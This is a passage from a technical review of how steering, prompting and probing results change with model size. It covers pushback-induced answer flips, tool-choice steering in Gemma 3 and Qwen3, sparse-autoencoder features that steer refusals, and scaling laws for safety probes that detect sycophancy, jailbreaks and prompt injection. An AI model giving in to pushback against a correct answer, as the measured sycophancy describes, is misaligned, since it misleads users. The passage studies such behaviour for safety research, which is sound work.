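| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

The ratio falls from each size to the next in both families, and that order is unlikely to arise by chance across the five Qwen2.5 sizes. The result contradicts the researchers' prediction, made before they collected data, that pushback would do more harm than good at every size.

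The ratio can look regular across model sizes even when one of its components reverses direction. In Qwen2.5, the flip rate rises from 0.5B to 1.5B and then falls, and in Llama 3 it also peaks at the middle size. The recovery rate rises with each increase in model size, perhaps because larger models more often encode the right answer to a question they first got wrong.

The ratio also compares rates rather than numbers of answers. Suppose a model first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. At the 14B rates, pushback would make about 12 correct answers wrong and about 5 wrong answers correct. These two numbers would be equal only if the model had started with about 60% correct.

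### How measurement can create a false reversal

When Aamir and Bin Adil switched one model from 32 bits per number to 16, 11.6% of the outcome labels changed with the BF16 format and 10.4% with FP16. They therefore ran every model at 32 bits.

The cause is usually a near tie between two possible next words. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tiny rounding difference can change which word the model picks, after which the rest of the answer diverges. Switching between the two 16-bit formats changed whether Qwen2.5-3B was right on 19 of 100 maths problems. Its total score changed by only one point because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. This cancellation would not protect a direction fitted on individual outcomes.

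Numerical precision can also affect neighbouring sizes differently. Du and colleagues found that the Qwen models they tested at 1.5B and 7B produced invalid numbers internally in FP16, while the 3B model did not. A comparison of sizes run in FP16 could therefore show failures at 1.5B and 7B but not at 3B. Results can also vary within one format when the batch size or the number of graphics cards changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that using 32 bits greatly reduces this variation.

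Counting withdrawn answers together with wrong ones can reverse a comparison between types of pushback. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer on 37 questions after plain doubt but not after an emotional appeal, and on 15 questions after an emotional appeal but not after plain doubt, a ratio of 0.41 for emotional to plain. When Aamir and Bin Adil also counted answers that the model withdrew without replacing, the ratio rose to 1.47, which made the emotional appeal look more effective.

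Between 50% and 99% of those apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, weren't about the answer. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends. These replies could make a merged score rise or fall with model size. Wording also affected flips. The earlier study found that Llama-3.2-1B was much more vulnerable to an emotional appeal than to plain doubt, but the difference disappeared with five wordings of each.

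Grading is another source of error. A search for the correct answer's text would count a reply as correct even if it mentioned that answer only to reject it. In the earlier study, this method understated the rate of giving in by 18 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 for Llama-3.2-1B. The language-model judge is more accurate, but it agreed with a human on only 81% of 200 exchanges. All 200 came from those two models, so the judge's error rate on larger models is unknown.

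Finally, the software can degrade one model's output but not another's. Aamir and Bin Adil had to generate text with TransformerLens, a library for inspecting and changing activations, to ablate a direction. Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of its replies in TransformerLens, compared with under 1% in the standard software, while Qwen2.5-7B showed no such problem. They used TransformerLens for both the ablated and unablated models to avoid confusing this fault with the effect of the ablation, and the loops were equally common in both conditions. If the looping replies didn't respond to the ablation, they would have shrunk a 4.8-point effect to about 4.2, which is still outside the interval for Llama-3.1-8B.

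## Steering the choice of tool in Gemma 3 and Qwen3

A language model acting as an agent has to choose between tools, such as a weather lookup and an email function. Steering can change the choice, and a program can score the result by checking which tool's name the model writes. In one study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, steering on an artificial list of tools succeeded more often with each increase in model size. On lists from realistic services, the same method often worked less well on the largest model than on the next largest. Part of this contrast comes from how tool names split into tokens, and part may come from using a steering strength only slightly above the minimum that works.

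### One vector for each tool

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that steered concepts in Qwen3, steered models' choice of tool. Their prompts list the available tools, add a user's request and begin the answer, so that the next thing the model writes is a tool's name. For each tool, they averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over two example requests. To switch the model from one tool to another, they added the second tool's average minus the first's, multiplied by the strength α. In the main tests, they made this change once, after the last layer, and let the model write the rest without further steering.

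The arguments in a tool call mostly follow from the tool's name. Writing the target tool's name into the prompt, without steering, produced about as many calls in that tool's format as steering did.

### A smooth series and two irregular ones

The artificial list has 15 tools, which make 210 ordered pairs. Wu and colleagues tested every pair with a request they had not used to build the vectors. The airline and retail lists come from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Each of these lists had only 30 trials per model, and they had also used the test requests to build the vectors. A trial counts as a success only if the model writes the target tool's full name.

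| Model | Artificial list, 210 pairs | Realistic list, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 31% | 60% (airline) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56% | 57% (airline) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73% | 70% (airline) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78% | 47% (airline) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45% | 23% (retail) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 37% (retail) |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 50% (retail) |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 77% (retail) |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 37% (retail) |

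If the order were random, steering success would rise with size across all four Gemma models and all five Qwen models only once in 2,880 times. The rise also doesn't depend on small models being bad at choosing tools. Gemma-3-1B picks the right tool without steering in only 112 of the 210 pairs, but when only the pairs a model gets right without steering are counted, success still rises at every step in size, from 32% to 78% in Gemma and from 48% to 78% in Qwen.

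### What thirty trials can show

The usual 95% interval for a success rate p from n trials is p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]. It works badly for small samples. If all 30 trials succeed, its width is zero, as though the true rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 trials, intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) gives as

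centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The formula pulls the centre towards one half, most strongly when n is small.

Qwen3-8B succeeded in 23 of 30 retail trials (p = 0.767). Its confidence interval is centred at 0.736 with a half-width of 0.146, so it runs from 59% to 88%. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 11 of 30, with an interval from 22% to 54%. The intervals don't overlap, so this simple comparison supports a fall in the success rate from 8B to 14B.

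Gemma's intervals on the airline list overlap, at 52% to 83% for the 12B model and 30% to 64% for the 27B, but two rates can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against judging such differences by eye and recommends an interval for the difference itself. Gemma's rate falls by 23 percentage points, or 1.9 standard errors. By Fisher's exact test, which needs no large-sample approximation, a difference that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Qwen's rate falls by 40 points, or 3.4 standard errors, and the same test puts the probability at about 0.4%.

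### Repeated pairs and many comparisons

Those figures treat the 30 trials as independent, but the trials cover only 24 to 27 different pairs of tools, and a repeated pair adds little information. If we count 24 trials instead of 30, Qwen's fall is 3.1 standard errors rather than 3.4.

The pairs also share tools, since each list has only nine tools with vectors. If success depended entirely on the target tool, the 30 trials would amount to nine observations, and Qwen's fall would be 1.9 standard errors. The effective number of observations is probably between nine and 30. Some of the error should also cancel between models, but measuring how much requires comparing them trial by trial.

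On the artificial list, accounting for shared tools makes the confidence intervals much wider. For Qwen3-14B, the Wilson interval, which treats all 210 pairs as independent, is 72% to 83%. When Wu and colleagues resampled the requests and the target tools instead, the interval widened to 57% to 95%. The intervals for neighbouring sizes overlap heavily, so the evidence for a smooth rise comes from the order of the whole series rather than any single step. Corrections for clustering can also fail when there are few observations, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard one still gave intervals with the wrong coverage.

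The number of comparisons also weakens the evidence. Wu and colleagues used a third realistic list, from a collection of public interfaces called ToolBench. With three lists, three steps between Gemma sizes and four between Qwen sizes, there were 21 chances to find a striking change. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of comparisons, which raises Qwen's 0.4% to about 8%. This is probably too strict, because comparisons that share items tend to rise and fall together, and Arawjo advises against Bonferroni in that case. Still, the first 30 trials can't establish the retail fall on their own, and they barely support the airline fall.

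### The falls return with new wordings

A repeat of the test gives much better evidence. An AI assistant wrote five new requests for each tool, from direct to casual, working only from the tools' names and parameters. Wu and colleagues fixed these requests before running any model and did not use them to build the vectors. Each list now had 150 trials per model.

| Model | Airline | Retail | ToolBench | All three |
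|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 49% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% | 44% | 31% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34% | 39% | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 49% | 38% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 61% | 31% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 31% | 33% | 39% |

Both falls appear again in the repeat run. Gemma's fall on the airline list is 34 points and Qwen's on the retail list is 30, which are 6.3 and 5.5 standard errors if the trials are independent. If the five wordings of a trial always succeeded or failed together, the falls would be only 2.8 and 2.4 standard errors, still more than chance would usually produce. The first run had already identified these two steps, so the repeat needs no correction for selecting them from 21.

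The repeat uses the same tools, however, so it shows only that these models are harder to steer on these lists. On ToolBench, neither of the largest models does worse than the next size down in its family, and Gemma-3-27B loses only five points on the retail list. An average over the three lists would hide these differences and make the largest model in each family look harder to steer in general.

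### Tools that share a first word

The names of four tools on the artificial list (get_weather, get_stock_price, get_news and get_directions) start with the same token, "get". A change made after the last layer, at the last prompt token, can affect only the first token the model writes. After "get", the model completes the name based on the request.

This limits success to at most 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%. The other 11 tools can each be reached from 14 starting tools, which makes 154 pairs. When a request for one of those 11 is steered to "get", the model completes the same name whichever of the four "get" tools was the target, so at most one of the four counts, which adds up to 11 pairs. Steering a request for one "get" tool toward another leads back to the original tool and adds none.

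Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B both reached the limit of 163, which is why their curves flatten, and the artificial list couldn't have shown a further gain. Wu and colleagues derived this limit from how the eight models with at least 4B parameters behave, and other models could complete the names differently.

The limit can also distort comparisons between scores below it. Gemma-3-4B switched tools on 56% of pairs and Qwen3-4B on 71%. Renaming the tools so that no two shared a first token raised the rates to 89% and 90%, so nearly all of the apparent gap between the models came from the names.

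On ToolBench, three interfaces from each subject area share a first token. Steering usually reaches the right area, but the vector largely doesn't determine which of the three the model then names. In the first run, every Gemma and Qwen3 model from 4B up scored between 30% and 37%, about what picking one of the three at random would give. These scores leave little room for a rise or a fall, which makes ToolBench weaker evidence against a general decline.

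A looser rule, which Wu and colleagues used in earlier runs, counts a trial as successful if the model only begins the name correctly. It changes the curves:

- On the artificial list, Qwen3 scores 67%, 92%, 88%, 98% and 99%, so a small dip appears at 4B.
- On the airline list, Gemma 3 scores 77%, 94%, 90% and 77%, with its peak at 4B instead of 12B. The 4B figure comes from a run with 50 trials, and a later run of 30 gave 77%.
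- On the retail list, Qwen3 scores 47%, 60%, 70%, 100% and 63%, the same shape as before.

In the retail result, the fall at 14B appears under both rules. Trouble finishing the name can't be the main cause, because the 14B model often failed to begin it.

According to the appendix on model scale, under the looser rule steering works on every chat model of 4B or more but unevenly on smaller ones, and a larger model is not always better. The benefit of chat training is smallest at 27B. On the airline list, Gemma-3-27B scored 97% without chat training and 77% with it. With 30 trials each, that difference is borderline (it would occur by chance about 5% of the time), but it suggests that the dip at 27B may come from training rather than size.

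Misses on the realistic lists have several causes. Steering missed the target in 87 of 180 airline and retail trials on Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 39 of these misses, the output contained the target's first word but continued into another name, and 14 of those names weren't on the list. In another 26, the model stayed with the original tool. In 17, it called a general-purpose tool named "think", including nine times by Gemma-3-4B on the retail list. Models of different sizes can differ in these tendencies, so the same vector method can fail at different rates for reasons largely unrelated to how well a model represents its tools.

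### Raising the score of one token

Steering after the last layer resembles simply adding a bonus to the score of the target's first token. Wu and colleagues removed the parts of their vectors that lay along the directions that set the scores of the listed tools' first tokens, then rescaled the vectors to their original length. This reduced the number of switches from 120 to 1 in Gemma-3-4B, from 148 to 2 in Qwen3-4B and from 126 to 0 in Llama-3.1-8B. Writing the target's first token into the answer worked on 137, 165 and 159 pairs respectively, more than steering did in each model.

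The bonus a model needs varies widely. Adding 20 to the score of the target's first token switched 57 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 136 in Qwen3-4B and 159 in Llama-3.1-8B. If models within a family differ in the same way, comparing last-layer steering across sizes partly measures how far ahead the original tool's score was.

Steering works differently in the middle of the network. About 60% of the way through Gemma-3-4B, the vector switched 92 pairs, while the target's output direction alone switched only 2. Removing that direction from the vector barely changed the result. But middle-layer steering was less effective overall, and the comparisons by size all use the last layer.

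### Strength

At α = 0.5, a request that starts at one tool's average ends up halfway to the other's, so the outcome could go either way. The main tests used 0.7, not far above that point. A sweep on 20 pairs of tools shows how much the choice matters:

| Strength α | Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Qwen3: 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30%, 0%, 20%, 50% | 20%, 25%, 20%, 30%, 35% |
| 0.7 | 45%, 95%, 95%, 100% | 50%, 80%, 85%, 100%, 100% |
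| 1.0 | 85%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 90%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
| 2.0 | 100% at every size | 100% at every size |

At a steering strength of 0.5, success varies irregularly with model size. At 0.7 it rises with size, and at 2.0 it is the same for every model except Gemma-3-270M, the smallest in the study, which stays at 20% at every strength. A difference of five percentage points is only one pair, so the details at 0.5 may be noise, but the overall pattern clearly changes with strength. With concept steering in Qwen3, success falls again at high strength. It doesn't here, probably because the researchers change only one token position, once, and the model writes normally afterwards.

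This may explain the falls on the realistic lists. If Qwen3-14B needs a slightly larger push than the 8B model on the retail tools, 0.7 could be enough for the 8B model but too little for the 14B. Repeating the retail and airline trials at 1.0 and 2.0 would test this.

### Which request is held out

Results on the artificial list also depend on the test request. Wu and colleagues had three requests per tool and normally tested on the third. When they held out each request in turn, Gemma-3-4B switched 80, 104 and 119 pairs, Qwen3-4B switched 115, 140 and 150, and Llama-3.1-8B switched 102, 129 and 125. The choice of request changed a model's score by as much as 39 pairs, or 19 percentage points.

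Most of that movement is common to all three models. Qwen3-4B stayed 31 to 36 pairs ahead of Gemma-3-4B whichever request was held out. Its lead over Llama-3.1-8B was less stable, ranging from 11 to 25 pairs.

A different request would probably not reverse the rise of 50 pairs from Qwen3-0.6B to 1.7B, or the first two steps in Gemma 3, which are 52 and 36 pairs. From 1.7B upwards, the Qwen3 steps are only 5, 12 and 2 pairs, so shifts like those between Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B could reorder these sizes. The rotation test included only one of these sizes.

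## Control through prompts and through learned features

Instead of averaging activations into a steering vector, researchers can ask for an output in the prompt or steer with a feature from a learned dictionary, a second network that breaks activations into interpretable parts. In one study of Qwen3, control through prompts grew with model size on all three tasks. Results for learned features are less consistent. The smaller of two Qwen3 models responded more strongly to rhyme features, and in Gemma 2 either the 2B or the 9B model can look more steerable, depending on the layer.

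### Which outputs a prompt can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a range of outputs a user can obtain by prompting. Each conversation starts with an opening line unrelated to the task. The user then requests an output with a certain property, such as a length of seven characters, and a program measures the result. If the output misses the target, an automatic reply describes the error and repeats the request, for up to five turns.

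A value is reachable from an opening if some request leads to it. The controllable set C contains the values that are reachable from at least 90% of openings. Coverage is the share of all possible values Y that C contains:

coverage = |C| / |Y|

If a model can write strings of eight of the ten possible lengths from nearly every opening, its coverage is 0.8.

Coverage of string lengths rose steadily from Qwen3-0.6B to 14B, with the largest gain between 0.6B and 1.7B. Coverage of formality levels also rose steadily. For average word length in a sentence, most of the improvement came suddenly at 4B.

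The way the study estimates coverage may exaggerate that jump. Cheng and colleagues sample a number of openings, k, and keep only the values that are reachable from every one of them. Their settings require at least 57 openings:

k ≥ ln(0.05 × 0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 56.9

This is stricter than the 90% in the definition. A value reachable from 95% of all openings would pass 57 random checks about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁷), while one reachable from 99.5% would pass about 75% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore produce a large jump in coverage. But the match between requested and delivered word lengths also improved suddenly at 4B, so the estimation method is probably not the whole explanation.

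Prompting doesn't require choosing a layer or steering strength, which removes one source of irregularity. Model size is still a poor predictor of which model will do better on a given task. With five examples in the prompt, Gemma-3-4B reached 61% of the word lengths and Qwen3-4B only 7%. On the task of writing an odd or even number, however, Qwen3-4B had full coverage and Gemma-3-4B did not.

### Accurate on average but not controllable

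Suppose users ask a model for an odd number half the time and an even number the other half. From 80% of openings it always does what the user asks, but from the other 20% it always writes an even number. It is right 90% of the time, but coverage is only 50%, because odd numbers are reachable from only 80% of openings and so fall outside the controllable set.

SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, had high average accuracy on the odd-or-even task but was not controllable, because its success depended on the opening. Average accuracy hides such failures, just as an average steering effect hides the inputs on which steering works in the wrong direction.

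Coverage is an incomplete measure of steerability because it counts a value as reachable if any request produces it. A model with high coverage can therefore still produce outputs that don't match what the user asks for. Two image generators in the study produced every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and delivered saturation was below 0.1. Qwen3-14B had the best coverage of formality in its family, yet its texts missed the requested level by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.33 for random levels.

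*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) tested how well 25 models can control their own activations when prompted to, and found no relation between this ability and parameter count.

### Rhyme features in two small Qwen3 models

Researchers train a dictionary on the activations of a finished language model. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature values z, most of them zero, and then uses those values to predict an activation y:

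z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

y ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most values to zero. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activation, so y is h. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the outputs of later MLPs. Each column of W_dec is a feature's decoder vector, the direction the feature adds when it is active. To steer with a feature, researchers add that direction to the residual stream.

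In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to change the rhymes in four-line poems. Each prompt stopped just before the final rhyming word. Jacopin subtracted the features for the poem's own rhyme, added one feature for a different ending, and measured the probability of a target word with that ending. The table gives the best result across all token positions and eight steering strengths. Both models' dictionaries came from the same developer and had 20,000 features per layer.

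| Model | Poem's rhyme | Probability before, per million | Probability after, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | -teen | 0.029 | 4.5 | 157 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | -teen | 0.11 | 1.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | -ation | 0.27 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | -ation | 0.21 | 0.82 | 3.8 |

The smaller model has the larger ratio for both rhymes, but this is weak evidence that it is more steerable. Each rhyme was tested on only one poem, and even if size made no difference, the smaller model would have the larger ratio on both poems a quarter of the time. On the -teen poem, much of its advantage comes from a lower starting probability. Its ratio is 9.6 times the larger model's, but its final probability is only 2.5 times as high.

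None of these changes would be visible in the models' writing. Even at the highest probability, 4.5 in a million, the target word would appear about once in 220,000 attempts. The ratios are also no larger than some from Jacopin's control runs on Llama-3.2-1B, and on Qwen3-0.6B with a different dictionary. In those runs, many random features and directions made the target word 10 to 200 times as likely.

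On the -teen poem, the intervention's effect came almost entirely from the added feature in the 0.6B model and mostly from the subtraction in the 1.7B model. When Jacopin left out the subtraction, the 0.6B model kept 96% of the effect, but the 1.7B model's ratio fell from 16.4 to 1.2.

### How one feature changed the result 10,000-fold

In another test on Qwen3-0.6B, Jacopin used an earlier dictionary with 16,000 features per layer. Adding the top feature for the new rhyme group made the target word, "myself", 3.5 times as likely. Adding the feature whose decoder vector was closest to that word made it 33,860 times as likely.

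The difference is so large because a word's probability depends exponentially on its score. As long as the word remains unlikely,

P(after) / P(before) ≈ e^(s × a)

where s is the steering strength and a is how much each unit of strength raises the word's score relative to the other words. At a strength of 25, a feature with a = 0.05 would give a ratio of about 3.5, and one with a = 0.42 would give a ratio of about 36,000. A moderate difference in how well two features match the target word can therefore change the ratio by four orders of magnitude. The final probability was still only 0.9%.

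Choosing the closest feature doesn't always work. When Jacopin used the same rule with the 20,000-feature dictionary, on the same model and poem, the ratio was only 5.4. The earlier dictionary probably happened to contain a feature that closely matched "myself", and the later one did not. On the -teen poems, a broader feature for the whole rhyme group worked about three times as well as the word-specific one.

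On the -ation poem, switching dictionaries within a single model changed the ratio about 6,000-fold, while switching model sizes changed it 1.4-fold. Jacopin concludes that the strength of the effect is a property of the transcoder, not the model. The comparison within Qwen3-0.6B supports this. The Gemma and Llama results support it less well because their dictionaries came from a different developer, so a difference between dictionaries could also be a difference between model families.

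### The wider trend from 0.6B to 14B

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that feature steering works better in larger Qwen3 models. They asked each model to complete a rhyming couplet and changed its rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and set features from another couplet to seven times their normal values. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

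Jacopin's result is consistent with this trend because it compares only the two smallest sizes, and either order between them would fit a general rise up to 14B. Those two sizes were also the weakest in Hanna and Ameisen's simpler test, in which models had to choose "a" or "an" before a word they had not yet written, such as "accountant". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", and only the 14B model chose "an" reliably.

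The studies also test different abilities. Hanna and Ameisen intervened a full line before the rhyme, while Jacopin's two-size comparison measured the next word. When Jacopin steered Gemma-2-2B at the line break before the last line, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change as intended. Jacopin also ran this test on Qwen3-0.6B but not on the 1.7B model.

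The rise up to 14B is probably due in part to the models getting better at rhyming. Without steering, the 14B model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time, so 40% is a large share of what steering could achieve. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a similar connection when they steered 23 models from 1B to 32B with difference-of-means vectors instead of a dictionary. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering, and larger models generally rhymed more consistently.

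The dictionaries could also contribute to the trend. Hanna and Ameisen used a separate transcoder for each layer, with 163,840 features at every model size. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so their dictionaries have fewer features per dimension. It isn't clear which models this favours. A dictionary with relatively few features may miss some concepts, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that features in larger dictionaries respond less reliably to the kind of text that should activate them.

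Hanna and Ameisen had a related problem when they looked for features that represent numbers. They found such features more often for small numbers than for large ones, and could not tell whether the models lacked features for the rest or the transcoders had missed them. Likewise, when a small model seems to have fewer features for planning, the transcoders may have missed some.

### Refusal features in Gemma 2

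Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 with features from sparse autoencoders. They mainly asked whether the arrangement of features in a dictionary predicts which ones will steer well, but their results also let us compare model sizes. They selected features related to harmful requests and added each one at strengths from 0.25 to 20. They set a threshold for each feature of raising the refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least ten percentage points.

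| Model | Layer | Depth | Features tested | Never reached threshold | Mean strength needed by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 100 | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 100 | 27% | 3.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 75 | 2.7% | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 100 | 46% | 4.83 |

Which model looks more steerable depends on whether the two are compared at the same layer number or at a similar relative depth. At layer 20, 2.7% of features failed in the 9B model, compared with 12% in the 2B model, but that layer is about halfway through the larger model and three quarters of the way through the smaller one. At nearly equal depths, 85% and 86% of the way through, the failure rates were 27% for the 2B model and 46% for the 9B.

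Neither result is likely to be due to chance. If the features were independent, a difference as large as the one at layer 20 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the difference at equal depth is 2.8 standard errors. The true uncertainty is larger, because Khan and colleagues tested all the features in a layer on the same prompts and many features resemble one another. A fair comparison would need held-out selection from many layers in each model.

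The average strength needed gives another conflicting result. At layer 20, the features that worked needed less strength in the 2B model than in the 9B (3.39 against 4.25). But these averages leave out the features that failed, and the 2B model had more of them. If each failed feature is assigned a strength of 20, the lowest it could have needed, the averages become 5.4 for the 2B model and 4.7 for the 9B.

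Much of the 46% failure rate at layer 36 may come from the choice of strengths. Khan and colleagues found that subtracting the failed features at a strength of 20 changed the refusal rate, and concluded that many would need a strength above 20 to reach the threshold. They used the same strengths at every layer, although residual norms differ between layers. At layer 24 of the 2B model, the norm was about 2.5 times as large as at layer 22, and steering there produced so much broken text that they left that layer out of their main analysis.

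The scoring may also make deep layers look worse. A program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and found only 57.5% of the refusals that a separate judge identified. Its agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a steering strength of 10 and 50% at a strength of 20. The program is therefore least accurate at measuring the effects of features that need strong steering.

### Variation from the dictionary itself

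*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the same type of autoencoder, trained twice on the same model and data, may produce different concepts. If a 2B model and a 9B model are steered with separately trained dictionaries, some of the difference in steering may therefore come from the two training runs.

The features that seem most important can vary the most between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models with a few extreme activation values. In these models, up to 99.9% of the variation in activations can lie along a single direction, and each training run represents that direction with a different set of features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one dictionary had no match in a second, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

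Standard quality scores may not reveal the problem. Delisle and Tan found that a dictionary could explain 99.96% of the total variation while missing 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training, the share of top features that appeared in both runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. If one size in a model family has more extreme activations than its neighbours, its dictionary could be less reliable for this reason alone.

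According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added penalties on a dictionary's weights during training, which made a larger share of features recur across runs and made steering with them more reliable.

Changing the dictionary doesn't always change the outcome. Khan and colleagues repeated the test at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary four times as large, and 11% of features failed instead of 12%, while the average strength was again 3.39. In that case, layer mattered much more than dictionary size.

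To separate the effects of model size and dictionary, researchers would have to train several dictionaries for each model from different random starting points and choose features by the same rule each time. A difference between sizes would be convincing if it were clearly larger than the differences between dictionaries for the same model. Testing a difference-of-means vector on the same prompts would also show whether the pattern appears without a dictionary.

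## Safety probes in five families, where the trend is smooth

Probes can also improve smoothly as models get larger. Wu and Wei trained safety probes on 20 base models from five families and measured the error, 1 − AUROC. The fitted error fell with model size in every family, on every task and for two kinds of probe. These probes were trained on up to a million labelled examples, while the irregular probe results come from a few hundred at most. Some larger models still had a higher error than the next size down, mostly when the probes were trained on few labels.

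### Six tasks built from minimal pairs

Wu and Wei built their own data because most public safety datasets are too easy to show a trend. On the 14 they could check, a classifier based only on which words appeared had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of them, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached at least 0.90 with just 32 labels, which leaves larger models little room to improve.

The new datasets consist of minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label:

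- **Truth:** a true statement, such as one about which military branch a person served in, and the same statement with a wrong branch.
- **Sycophancy:** a user makes a true or a false claim, and the assistant agrees with it either way.
- **Policy violation:** the same content appears once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't.
- **General harm:** a harmful request, such as how to print twenty-pound notes, and a harmless twin about stage money.
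- **Jailbreak:** the same kind of request sits inside text meant to make a model comply, or in a simple code.
- **Prompt injection:** the request sits inside something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

The six tests are not independent, because the sycophancy task reuses facts from the truth task and the last two tasks draw on the general-harm requests.

For each model and task, Wu and Wei trained probes on ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labels. They ran each size with three random seeds, which drew different training examples, and tested the probes on 36,000 other examples. At an AUROC of 0.75, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.003 for a test set of that size, compared with 0.024 for the 400 evaluation-awareness prompts. The true error is somewhat larger because some tasks repeat the same request in ten different wrappers.

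The main probe, CC++, reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. The other probe is a logistic regression on one layer at the last prompt token.

### The size law

With a million labels, the error follows a power law in the number of parameters N, in billions:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

For truth in Qwen2.5, the predicted error at 1 billion parameters (A) is 0.15, and the exponent α, which sets how fast the error falls with size, is 0.22. Each doubling in size multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. The measured error falls from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and all seven models are within 0.012 of the curve.

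Curves of this form also fit the other families, but with very different slopes. The table gives the results for the CC++ probe on truth. B is a constant from the label law below.

| Family | Sizes | α | Error after doubling size | Largest deviation | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.22 | × 0.86 | 0.012 | 3,427 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.41 | × 0.76 | 0.018 | 404 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.34 | × 0.79 | 0.015 | 1,252 |
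| Ministral 3 | 3 | 0.10 | × 0.93 | 0.006 | 1,449 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 0.17 | × 0.89 | – | 2,848 |

The close fit means less for the shorter series. OLMo 3 has only two sizes, so its curve has to pass through both. Wu and Wei show how unstable short series are by fitting the law to every run of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes. The fitted α ranges from −0.08 to 0.57 for runs of two sizes, from 0.10 to 0.28 for three, and from 0.17 to 0.25 for four. A researcher who tested only two neighbouring sizes could have found a steep improvement or a slight decline.

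For the CC++ probe, α is positive in all 30 combinations of six tasks and five families, ranging from 0.04 to 0.63. Within Qwen2.5, policy violation has the loosest fit, with an average deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 for the other tasks. Wu and Wei suggest that the policy violation labels are noisier, because they mix human votes, listed categories and language model judgements.

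Larger models usually have more layers for the CC++ probe to read. To separate the effect of depth from that of size, Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B. Over the six tasks, the larger model's error averaged about 0.70 times the smaller one's, as the law predicts from parameter counts alone. Depth therefore doesn't explain the trend here, though it looked like a possible reason for the steering dip in Pythia.

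The best layer for the last-token probe is also much more stable than in the evaluation-awareness results, where it moved between the two ends of the network. On truth with 100,000 labels, it is 64% to 80% of the way through the network in all seven Qwen2.5 models.

### The label law

With few labels, every model's probe starts near an error of 0.5, which is guessing. As the number of labels D grows, the error falls towards the floor E(N) that the size law gives:

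E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The last fraction is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that the probe has not yet closed. It equals one half when D = B/√N. For truth in Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400, so the probe closes half the gap with about 1,200 labels for the 7B model and about 400 for the 72B.

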